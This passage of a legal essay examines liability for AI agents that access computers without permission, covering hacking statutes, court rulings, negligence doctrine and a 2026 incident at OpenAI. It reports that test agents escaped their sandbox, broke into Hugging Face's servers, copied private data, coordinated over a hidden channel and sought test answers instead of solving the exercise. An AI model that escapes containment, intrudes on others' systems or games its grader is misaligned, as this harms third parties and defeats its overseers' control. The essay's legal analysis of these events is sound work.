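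WhatsApp presented evidence that the customers had a smaller role. A customer entered a phone number and gave the command to install, and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. It used a modified version of WhatsApp, built by NSO, to send messages through WhatsApp's servers that ordinary users could not send. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled without a trial that NSO had violated the CFAA and the CDAFA and had broken WhatsApp's terms of service. She also sanctioned NSO for failing to hand over the Pegasus source code as ordered, so the ruling rests partly on a record that NSO left incomplete.

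In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of responding to the attack, and about $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton reduced the punitive damages that October to about $4 million, nine times the compensatory award. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, although NSO had warned that such an order might put it out of business. NSO appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

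The NSO case differs from Amazon's in ways that matter for T3. A Comet user has an Amazon account and asks Comet to go there, whereas NSO's customers had no permission from the people whose phones they entered. The customers chose which phone to enter, but NSO's engineers chose to reach it through WhatsApp. WhatsApp also accused NSO of creating accounts and leasing servers for the attacks, which goes well beyond answering requests from the customer's software.

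A tool can have more than one operator, although T3 refers to "whoever" operates it as if there were always just one. The judgment was against NSO, but the governments also took part by selecting the victims and reading the results. A court could hold a customer and a vendor responsible for different parts of the same intrusion, so proving that the customer was an operator does not prove that the vendor was not.

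### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

California's wiretapping law has produced a different test. Section 631 of the state's Penal Code forbids reading a communication in transit without the consent of everyone taking part. Under this section, someone who tape-records their own phone call is not eavesdropping, because they are a party to the conversation. An outsider who listens in on another extension is eavesdropping, even if a party to the call invited them. Companies now hire vendors to record or analyse what customers type and say, and judges have to decide whether the vendor is more like the tape recorder or the outsider.

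In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the weight-loss company Noom used software from a vendor called FullStory to record what visitors typed and clicked on its website. The plaintiffs had not claimed that FullStory used the recordings for its own purposes, so the judge treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, supplying a tool that Noom used to record its own conversations.

In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), Judge Charles Breyer rejected that test in a case about a vendor that recorded people filling in an insurance form. Section 631 bans reading an intercepted communication and separately bans using it. Breyer reasoned that if a vendor had to use the data before it could be liable for reading it, the ban on use would be redundant. He asked instead whether the vendor was capable of using the data for its own ends, but he dismissed the claim because the plaintiff had sued too late.

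*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied Breyer's test to AI. Google sells call centres a product that can answer callers, transcribe what they say and suggest replies to human staff. People who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google for listening in. Google said its terms barred it from training its models on the calls without the client's permission. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly claimed that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its models, whether or not it did. Wu notes that courts still disagree over whether to use this capability test or the one in *Graham*.

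Under either test, an offline copy of IDA Pro counts as a tape recorder, because Hex-Rays receives nothing. It is less clear whether a hosted model does. Under *Graham*, a developer that processes a customer's data only to answer the customer is still part of the customer's equipment. Under *Ambriz*, a promise not to train on the data may not be enough, but a system that deletes the data immediately could be. Perplexity would probably pass the *Graham* test, since Chesney found that it received the session data to carry out the user's tasks, but it might fail the *Ambriz* test.

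### The router cases

Three tests emerge from these decisions. One depends on whose machine connects to the computer in question, another on who chooses the target, and the third on who can use the data that comes back. In cases 1 and 2, where the analyst only studies code, none of them changes much. She makes the copy and asks the questions, and neither IDA nor the chat model connects to anybody's server on her behalf. The developer in case 2 does receive the code she pastes, so the third test could matter if the code was confidential. In cases 3 and 4, where an agent logs in to another company's server, the tests give these answers:

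| Test | Case 3: the analyst's agent | Case 4: the developer's own trial |
|---|---|---|
| Whose machine connects to the server? | The analyst's, or the developer's if the agent runs in its cloud | The developer's |
| Who chose the target? | The analyst chose the router, and nobody chose the server | The developer's staff chose the router, and nobody chose the server |
| Who can use the copied files? | The analyst, and the developer if the files pass through its model and it keeps them | The developer |

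If the agent in case 3 runs on the analyst's own computer, the Perplexity ruling could be read to mean that she accessed the server, although it concerned shoppers who asked the Assistant to go to Amazon. The analyst asked the agent to go only to the router. A court could hold that she accessed the server because her machine made the connection, and then acquit her for lack of intent, which the CFAA also requires. It could also hold that the ruling does not cover her, because the panel assumed a user who directs the agent to the site.

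The second test raises a problem in case 3 that the older cases did not have, because no person chose the route. In *Cartoon Network* the customer picked the programme, and in the WhatsApp case the governments picked the phones and NSO picked the route. In case 3 the analyst picked the router, but the model's output determined the route through the other company's server. That makes the developer look a little like NSO, whose system also determined whose computers to go through. But NSO's engineers built that route on purpose, while the developer in case 3 had never heard of the server.

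An older idea about shared passwords helps with part of case 3. The law professor Orin Kerr explains it in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a comment in Reason written before the Perplexity ruling. If a professor gives an assistant the password to an email account and asks her to collect the students' homework, the assistant has permission to log in. Someone who uses a password for their own ends is in the same position as someone who guessed or stole it. The agent in case 3 found its password in the router, and neither the server's owner nor any account holder had lent it to the analyst, so the login was unauthorised whoever made it. Kerr's test can establish whether there was permission to enter, but not who entered.

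The Perplexity ruling does not help the developer in case 4, because the developer has no customer to name as the operator. It might still argue in its defense that it did not intend the entry.

### Whether the answer should depend on system architecture

The first test gives an awkward result if the analyst in case 3 switches from an agent on her laptop to a cloud version of the same product. She types the same sentence, the model produces the same commands, and those commands delete the same files from the server. But the connection now comes from the developer's machine, so the developer may be the one who accessed the server.

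Wu's main objection to the Perplexity ruling is that a test based on where the software runs will protect ordinary users' tools less and less, even if the tools do exactly what Comet does. This is because AI companies are moving their agents off users' computers and onto their own. ChatGPT's agent, for example, carries out tasks on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. Wu also objects that the software's location is a poor basis for deciding whether a federal crime has taken place, because neither the user nor the website can see at the moment of access which machine is running it.

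Companies might also evade responsibility. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. A company can follow that advice without giving up much control over what the agent does, just as Grokster and StreamCast dropped the central index and kept the file-sharing business. The panel hinted that a vendor that helps its users enough becomes the actor, but Goldman complains that it didn't say how much help is enough. He expects inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

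Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the agent would have the user's permission to enter the website, wherever the software runs, unless the website's operator could show that the company was using the visit for its own purposes. Wu finds support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's files for customers who were entitled to them. Oracle's terms prohibited that method of downloading, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that using a prohibited method to download files does not violate the CDAFA if the downloader is allowed to have them.

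The errand test works well for shopping, and it would give the same answer whether the agent runs on a laptop or in the cloud. It works less well for case 3, because the agent had stopped doing the analyst's errand but had not started one for the developer. On Wu's account, the agent's visit would be authorised only as far as a visit by the analyst herself would have been, and she had no right to enter the server. The unauthorised entry would therefore count as hers, although she did not want it. The test gives a clear answer in case 4, since the only errand was the developer's.

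The best defence of the architecture test is that the CFAA is a law against breaking in, which has always depended on who enters. A friend who guides a shopper around a store by phone has not entered the store, even if every step was the friend's idea. In its brief, EFF argues that courts should give the statute's words their technical meaning, and in technical terms only the browser communicated with Amazon. Kieran McCarthy, also writing on Technology & Marketing Law Blog, welcomes the ruling as better than the one it replaced, though he notes that it did not revoke *Power Ventures* outright, as some might have hoped. The test also partly answers Wu's point about notice, because a developer can check its own architecture before releasing a product but can't check in advance whether every customer will use the agent for a permitted task.

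The phone comparison weakens as the user does less. A Comet user who watches the screen and can stop the purchase resembles the shopper. A user who sets an agent running overnight supplies little more than the connection, and all the decisions are made on the company's servers. The panel may have had such cases in mind when it left open how much control would be too much. A rule that considers only the connection could blame users of such agents merely because their equipment supplied it.

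The test does less harm if it decides only the hacking claim. Companies that lose under the CFAA can still sue for breach of contract, trespass or negligence without having to show whose machine made the connection. The server's owner in case 3 could accept that the analyst accessed it and still argue that the developer was careless in selling an agent that used any password it found.

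## Whether unpredictability changes who is responsible

If the owner of the server in case 3 sues for carelessness, the analyst and the developer can both say they did not know the agent would go there. This is premise A2, which usually appears with A1, that nobody chose the agent's steps. People support both premises by calling language models unpredictable, a word with at least four meanings in this argument. A program's output may be random, its workings may be opaque, it may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, or it may be free to choose its own means toward a goal. People can be excused from liability for carelessness if nobody could have foreseen the harm. The other three mostly affect how hard a case is to prove, or whose intention a court should examine.

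### What "unpredictable" can mean

Output is random when the same input can produce different results. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same request can diverge within a few words. A program's workings are opaque when people cannot explain a result even with access to the whole program. Foreseeability depends less on the software than on what a careful person in the defendant's position would have expected. A program has free choice of means, the property A1 describes, when the user supplies a goal and the program finds the steps.

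The table applies these meanings to a fuzzer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), a simple trading algorithm and an AI agent.

| Program | Random output | Opaque workings | Unforeseeable harm | Free choice of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Yes, on purpose | No | Rarely, since its job is to cause crashes | No |
| Worm | Often, in picking the next computer | No, once someone disassembles it | The particular victims, but not that it will spread | Only among methods its author wrote |
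| Trading algorithm | No | Not to its author | Possibly, if a market breaks down | No, it follows a formula |
| AI agent | Usually | Yes | Depends on the task and on what earlier agents have done | Yes |

Randomness is a poor excuse for harm done with a fuzzer. A fuzzer may send a million malformed files to a program, and nobody knows which one will cause a crash. An analyst who aims it at a hospital's live booking system cannot defend herself by saying that the file that crashed it was random, because she decided to send random files to a system that patients needed. Similarly, a jury convicted Robert Morris even though his 1988 worm spread much faster than he expected.

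A developer can also easily remove the randomness from a language model by setting the software to take the most probable token every time. The agent will then do the same thing on every run, apart from small variations in how the hardware does arithmetic. A1 doesn't depend on randomness, because nobody would have chosen the login to the server even if the agent repeated it every time under that setting.

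Opacity is a more serious difference between an agent and the other three programs. With IDA Pro, an analyst can recover every instruction in a worm and find the one that picks the next target. A language model's file contains billions of numbers, and none of them corresponds to a decision to try a password found in a router. But the agent's log can list its commands in order, so the server's owner can often establish what happened without knowing why the model produced them. That is usually enough to prove who caused the damage, but it may not prove that a particular flaw in the model's training caused it.

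### Automatic and autonomous programs in contract law

A contract depends on what the parties agreed, so contract law had to deal with unattended software early. By the 1990s, companies were letting computers place and accept orders with nobody watching. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every American state except New York has since adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers transactions for someone without a person reviewing them, such as an online bookshop's ordering system. Its official comments state T3 and give a reason for it. They call the program "a tool of" the person who employs it, and explain that the employer of a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own".

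The drafters saw that the reason might not last. They assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, but thought that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", for instance by writing themselves new instructions. Courts could then interpret the definition to account for these abilities. The drafters did not explain whether the user would become less responsible or whether the definition would also cover more capable tools, so both sides of the argument can cite them. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes the second view, reading the definition as broad enough that today's shopping agents can probably bind the people who use them.

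TinyFish's *The load bearing word* points to a weakness in that view. According to another official comment, the parties' intention can be found in "the programing and use of the machine". This makes sense for a stock system that reorders when supplies fall below a number somebody typed in, because the code expresses that intention. But nobody has typed in a comparable rule for an agent that compares suppliers and negotiates a price.

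The leading court decision on the point concerns a trading algorithm. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did most of the market-making on it with its own program, Quoter. B2C2 traded there with software written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. When the exchange had too few orders for the software to calculate a price, it used a fallback "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. That was roughly 250 times the normal rate. In April 2017 Quoine neglected to update several of its systems, and Quoter stopped working properly. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed to trade, and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's deep price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

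Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 could not enforce a bargain it knew to be mistaken. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The trial judge resolved this by asking whose knowledge explained what the machine did. He reasoned that for a kitchen blender it is the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, but for a robot or trading software it is the programmer.

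Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) agreed. Boonen's program was deterministic, which they defined as always giving the same output for the same input, and could do only what he had programmed it to do. The court therefore examined what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had realised, or ought to have realised, that only someone making a mistake would accept his deep price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. The court found that he had not, so the contracts stood. He had included the price partly to keep the software running and partly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he would have needed to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know how the trades would come about.

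Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought it artificial to judge a trade by what one man had in mind months earlier, and preferred to ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen's own reaction suggested that a trader would have suspected a system fault, since at 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, because B2C2 had recognised the error at once and nobody who had relied on the trades would have been harmed. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever they produce.

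The majority's method works badly for AI agents. In Boonen's case, it mattered that he had written the rule that set the price, and the word "deterministic" doesn't quite capture this. A language model with random sampling turned off also gives the same output for the same input, so it meets the court's definition, but examining its developer's mind would not explain why it tried a password. The trial judge suspected that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

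One part of the majority's reasoning carries over to agents. For the judges, it was enough that a programmer had foreseen the type of mistake, even if not the precise one, and they would have counted anything he learned while the program was running. A developer that discovers its agents are using other people's passwords, and leaves them running, could not rely on what it believed at launch. Mance's approach would also work for an agent, since it doesn't require anyone to have planned the step. But his approach is a way of undoing a bargain, and although a court can return bitcoin, it can do little about files that somebody has already copied and read.

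The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) deals directly with AI. It was drafted by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Suppose a hotel tells an AI agent to restock its towels and the agent orders 10,000 instead of the usual 1,000. Under Article 7 of the model text, the parties can agree in advance who counts as having placed the order. If they haven't, it is "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Here that is the hotel, which cannot disown the order merely because the outcome was unexpected.

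Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the hotel a limited way to avoid the consequences. According to UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), the supplier cannot rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it and the supplier knew or ought to have known this. A supplier that had sold the hotel 1,000 towels every spring for a decade would probably have to ask before shipping ten times as many. The article applies whether the agent malfunctions or works as designed.

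Under this scheme, surprise does not affect whose act the order was, but it can affect the legal consequences of that act. A2 tends to merge these two questions. Like the tool argument, the guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, but it still lets users disown some of what those tools do. It also leaves open any claim the hotel may have against the company that provided the agent. UNCITRAL's delegates considered a rule for determining what a user knew or intended from how the system was designed and put into operation, but they left the matter to judges.

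All these rules concern people who have chosen to deal with each other through machines. The owner of the server in case 3 made no such choice. It had never heard of the analyst and could hardly have negotiated terms with them, so its claim belongs to tort.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A defendant is liable in negligence only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, but the exact way the harm comes about need not be foreseeable. English courts took some time to settle on this rule. LawTeacher's *Intervening Acts and Remoteness Lecture* describes the *Polemis* case of 1921, in which a stevedore dropped a plank into a ship's hold. The plank struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The court imposed liability because the fire followed directly from the carelessness, even though nobody could have expected a spark.

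In 1961 the Privy Council rejected that approach in *The Wagon Mound*. A ship's crew had carelessly let oil escape into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged a wharf. The trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, so they did not have to pay for the fire. *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, decided two years later, shows how little foresight the newer rule requires. Post Office workers had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but a careful person would have predicted that a child might get burned, so the House of Lords held the Post Office liable. American courts often reach similar results by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

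Under this rule, it doesn't help the developer in case 3 that nobody could have named the server in advance. Developers build sandboxes and approval settings partly to stop agents from entering computers without permission, so they already have that kind of harm in mind. The analyst knew less about the agent than its developer, but as a security professional she would struggle to claim that the possibility had never occurred to her. In case 4, the staff were measuring how well the model could find weaknesses in a device, so a break-in was close to what they were testing for.

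Under this rule, the parties can still argue about how broadly to describe the harm. "Unauthorised access to a computer" is plainly foreseeable. A defendant will prefer "a login to an unconnected company's server, using a password left in a router", which is less foreseeable. *Hughes* supports the broader description, because the Lords required only that burns be foreseeable, not burns from an explosion.

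A defendant can also escape liability for foreseeable harm if a superseding cause intervenes, meaning a later event so independent of the original carelessness that a court treats it as the real cause. In *Clay v TUI UK Ltd* (2018), a hotel guest was locked out on a balcony, stepped onto a ledge to reach the next one, and fractured his skull when the ledge gave way. He argued that the relevant harm was injury while trying to escape from the balcony, however it happened. He lost because the Court of Appeal accepted the trial judge's view that climbing out, when there was no emergency, was a new and independent act.

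Superseding causes come from outside, typically from another person's free choice or an extraordinary natural event, so a developer would have difficulty arguing that its agent's decision to log in was one. The developer sold the agent, and the analyst started it. If a man lights a bonfire and it jumps the fence in a surprising place, he still cannot call the fire an independent cause. In American law, even another person's choice does not always break the causal connection. A caretaker who carelessly leaves a block of flats unlocked may be liable to a tenant whose flat is burgled, because the lock was there to keep burglars out.

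### Karnow and Calo on software that surprises its makers

Every accident has countless causes, and courts narrow them down by asking which ones a person could reasonably have foreseen. Curtis Karnow, a technology lawyer who later became a judge in California, argued in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) that this test would fail for autonomous programs. He imagined an air traffic control system called Alef, made up of many intelligent programs that exchange data and adapt to one another. After a disaster, he argued, nobody could isolate what any single program had contributed. Nobody could have foreseen the failure either, since people use such programs to find solutions that their makers didn't specify. A court would then have no principled way to choose a defendant. Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry", which would certify programs for a fee based on their riskiness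 and pay victims regardless of who was at fault.

Karnow's point about tangled programs has held up better than his point about foresight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly observes that responsibility is harder to assign as people and technical components share more of the work. If agents from five companies had been exchanging messages before one of them entered the server, the server's owner might never find out which company's agent was to blame. But case 3 involves one agent and one set of commands. As for foresight, a maker that knows its program will find solutions nobody specified also knows that some may be harmful. Karnow's argument works only if the *kind* of harm was unforeseeable, and a new solution doesn't prove that it was.

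Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has described a case in which the kind of harm might be new. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he used "emergent" to describe useful behaviour that a system's designers did not anticipate. He worried that prosecutors would find nobody who intended the resulting harm and that tort plaintiffs would find nobody who foresaw it. In a 2018 column, he gives the example of a hybrid car that learns to save fuel. The software finds that the car performs best if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs the petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the family. The manufacturer had considered collisions but not carbon monoxide from a parked car.

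The example of Calo's car makes the best case for A2 because the rule in *Hughes* does not defeat it, at least if a court describes the harm narrowly. One answer is that an engineer who lets software start an engine unattended ought to consider where the exhaust will go. Another is that the defence would work only for the first deaths, because every manufacturer would then know about the danger, and a claim over deaths the following year would be strong. Developers of AI agents are already in that later position with break-ins. The incidents of 2026 received wide publicity, so unauthorised access to a computer is no longer strange enough to support the defence. An agent could still do something as strange as Calo's car did, and its developer might then have a good defence to a claim in negligence.

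### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made a broader argument, about moral responsibility as well as liability. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it.
2. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer or the operator meets that condition.
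3. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do.
4. Neither of them can therefore fairly be held responsible.
5. Society is not realistically going to give up such machines, so it will face harms for which nobody is responsible on any traditional view.

The third step fits today's language models imperfectly. Matthias was describing machines that keep learning while they work. A language model does most of its learning in training, and its weights normally stay fixed while customers use it. Its behaviour still depends on the input it receives during a task, but the developer can run the same model through thousands of trials before anyone buys it. These trials can show how often the model goes outside the limits of a task, though they won't reveal everything it might do.

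Most critics focus on the first step of the argument. Someone who cannot control a process may still have controlled whether it started. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day cannot control where the flames go, but we still blame him for lighting the fire. These critics argue that choosing to run an unpredictable system is itself a reason to hold someone responsible, and that the unpredictability counts against them if they knew or should have known about it.

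Supporters of the reply sometimes overlook that deciding to run an AI agent may not be a fault in itself. Burning stubble in a high wind is a bad idea, but companies run agents every day for good reasons and mostly without incident. If running an agent is reasonable, the victim has to show some further fault, such as needless network access or a missing sandbox. Without one, the victim has no remedy in negligence and would need a rule of strict liability. The reply also doesn't establish intent, since the farmer risked burning his neighbour's barn but didn't set out to do so.

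*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) accepts that there are limits to predicting and explaining what a learning robot will do, and treats responsibility for the damage as something policy has to shape with those limits in mind. A legislature can decide who pays compensation, but blame is harder to assign by policy. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides Matthias's problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (people's sense of their own duty to prevent harm). Even if a developer's insurer paid the server's owner in full, the public might still have no explanation of what went wrong.

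### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on autonomous acts

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under one of England's most senior judges, Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to say in advance how English courts would handle these problems. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written for the taskforce by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law applies to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce published the final statement on 7 July 2026. It is not binding, but Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, expects it to influence judges, who have had few such cases so far.

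The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to Robolawyer (2026), a blog whose author attended the public consultation on the draft, three features make a technology autonomous: the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the process in between is opaque, and people have limited ability to control the output. Software that follows fixed rules, such as Boonen's, falls outside the definition. These features overlap with the meanings of "unpredictable" set out above, but they do not include foreseeability of harm. The taskforce can therefore call a system unpredictable and still hold its developer liable for harm that was foreseeable.

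The taskforce largely agrees with T4 about misuse by other people. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers may stab people but is not generally liable, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The developer is likewise unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse that it could and should have prevented. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be to make the developer liable.

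The taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". These acts resemble human decisions in substance, but if they broke the chain of causation as the criminal's decision does, there might be nobody left to hold responsible, because the criminal can be sued and the software cannot. Much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have done.

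This is the rule from *Hughes* with "acts" in place of "harm", and under it the conclusion that nobody pays doesn't follow from A2. One objection to the taskforce's reasoning is that the lack of another defendant doesn't prove this one was at fault. The bonfire argument is a better justification, because it treats an agent's act as part of what its developer and user set in motion. The taskforce also doesn't settle whether the developer or the user should pay. Freshfields reads the statement as making careless users and developers of narrowly targeted products more likely defendants than the makers of general-purpose models. In case 3 that would favour a claim against the analyst, or against a company that had built a general model into a product specifically for security testing. In case 4 the same company has all of these roles.

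Opacity can still make a claim hard to prove. According to the Law Gazette, the statement acknowledges that "liability gaps" may emerge where a victim cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. Robolawyer notes that the draft proposed one way to narrow these gaps. If a defendant should have kept records and did not, a court may read the victim's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. An agent's opacity may therefore weaken the defense of a company that runs it without keeping its logs.

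## Intent under hacking law and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026

A person who should have foreseen that an agent might break into a computer may have to pay for the damage, but is not usually a criminal for that reason alone. Premise A3 lists control, foresight and intent as though any one of them were enough, but the main offences in the CFAA require intent. An incident very similar to case 4 happened at OpenAI in July 2026, with no customer involved, and the company later published a detailed account of what its staff had known and when.

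### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. Staff had left out the filters that stop released models from doing high-risk hacking, because they wanted to know what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

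Some agents got stuck on the test, got out of the sandbox, and looked for the answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table below gives the main dates from OpenAI's blog post and technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from training runs that should have had no such access | One team saw an agent do this |
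| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service that many tests shared | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the routes they knew of; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet and searched for answers | No alert yet |
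| 11–13 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data | No alert yet |
| 19–21 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own computers | An alert on 19 July led staff to the connection with Hugging Face the next day; OpenAI announced it on 21 July |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had identified the intruder, reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected, which suggests that nobody handling the matter at OpenAI knew who was responsible.

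Published figures for the scale of the attack differ, mostly because they count different things. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions between early on 9 July and 13 July, when the company cut off access. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, gives roughly 17,000 in under two days. The shorter period fits the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's production systems, while the longer one includes their earlier activity elsewhere. The alert also dates the escape to 9 July, but OpenAI's later and fuller account has agents back on the internet on 8 July. According to a complaint against OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 1,200 agents used a hidden channel to communicate, and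 about 700 of those joined the attack.

All this effort did not help the agents. OpenAI found that most of them already had the correct answer. They had generated reasoning that the grader would also check how they got it, but the grader OpenAI was using did not check this.

### Incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests, more than 141,000 of them according to Faegre Drinker, another law firm. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found its models had entered the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although its staff had told the models there was no connection. By late September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting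 by MIT Technology Review.

Tucker reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration when one of its models hacked another company during a test, and that Google has made a similar disclosure. LawAI, a research institute, lists the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that have announced serious failures to contain an agent. Outside researchers then discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and the programming site RubyGems in May. OpenAI had not disclosed either takeover. In September it acknowledged that its models had also got into Australian government systems.

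These cases differ from a prosecutor's point of view. A company that wrongly believes its laboratory is sealed has made a mistake about the facts. But by 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents get out of the sandbox and take over an internal service. OpenAI is therefore the most likely of these companies to have had the state of mind the CFAA requires, if any of them did.

### The mental element of each offence

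The four CFAA offences below are the most relevant to case 4. Each has a mental requirement for the defendant's conduct, and some have a second one for the damage.

| Clause of section 1030 | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | *Intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access | Obtaining information; no damage necessary |
| (a)(5)(A) | *Knowingly* causing the transmission of a program, code or command | *Intentionally* causing damage without authorisation |
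| (a)(5)(B) | *Intentionally* accessing a protected computer without authorisation | *Recklessly* causing damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | *Intentionally* accessing a protected computer without authorisation | Causing damage and loss, with no further mental element |

Suppose a man logs in to a hospital's server without permission to read his neighbour's medical file. He commits the (a)(2) offence as soon as he reads it. If the login also crashes the server, he is guilty under (a)(5)(B) if he knew that might happen, and under (a)(5)(C) even if he did not expect it. Now suppose an engineer at a nearby clinic carelessly sets up a backup program that connects to the hospital's server by mistake and crashes it. She has caused the same damage, perhaps recklessly, but neither (a)(5)(B) nor (a)(5)(C) applies to her because she never meant to enter the hospital's computer.

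The engineer's position is easy to overlook because (a)(5)(B) is commonly called the recklessness provision. Cohen and colleagues, who quote the clause in full, may well be right that a test with the safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless. But recklessness applies only to the second half of the clause, which concerns damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers, and recklessness about damage cannot prove that. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* correctly says that even the offences that punish carelessness require intentional access.

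Clause (a)(5)(A) requires that someone knowingly transmit a command and intend to cause damage. It does not require proof of access. OpenAI's staff knowingly started agents whose job was to send hostile commands to a target, but they intended the agents to attack only OpenAI's own test programs. Under every clause, the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant intended either the entry or the damage.

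Whether the agents caused damage could also be disputed. The statute defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, which fits a crashed server better than a copied file. OpenAI's agents mostly copied data, but they also altered a private collection of Hugging Face's code, which is closer to the definition. Clause (a)(2) best describes what happened to Hugging Face and does not require damage, but it still requires intentional access.

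OpenAI wanted its agents to break into things during the test, and they did. But a company may break into its own computers, so an intention to do that is not an intention to enter anyone else's without permission. Congress had this distinction in mind in 1986, when it changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the access offences. The Senate committee explained that it wanted to reach deliberate intrusions and not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones".

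A civil claim under the CFAA faces the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues think a plaintiff might recover damages under the statute's civil provision on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. But the plaintiff must have suffered loss because of a violation, so it has to prove the elements of one of the offences, including intent. The same provision also bars suits for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could lose a CFAA claim even if it proved that OpenAI built a poor sandbox.

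British law has a similar gap. To commit the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act, a person must intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they know their act is unauthorised. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm should itself be an offence, which would fill the gap.

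### Robert Morris's worm

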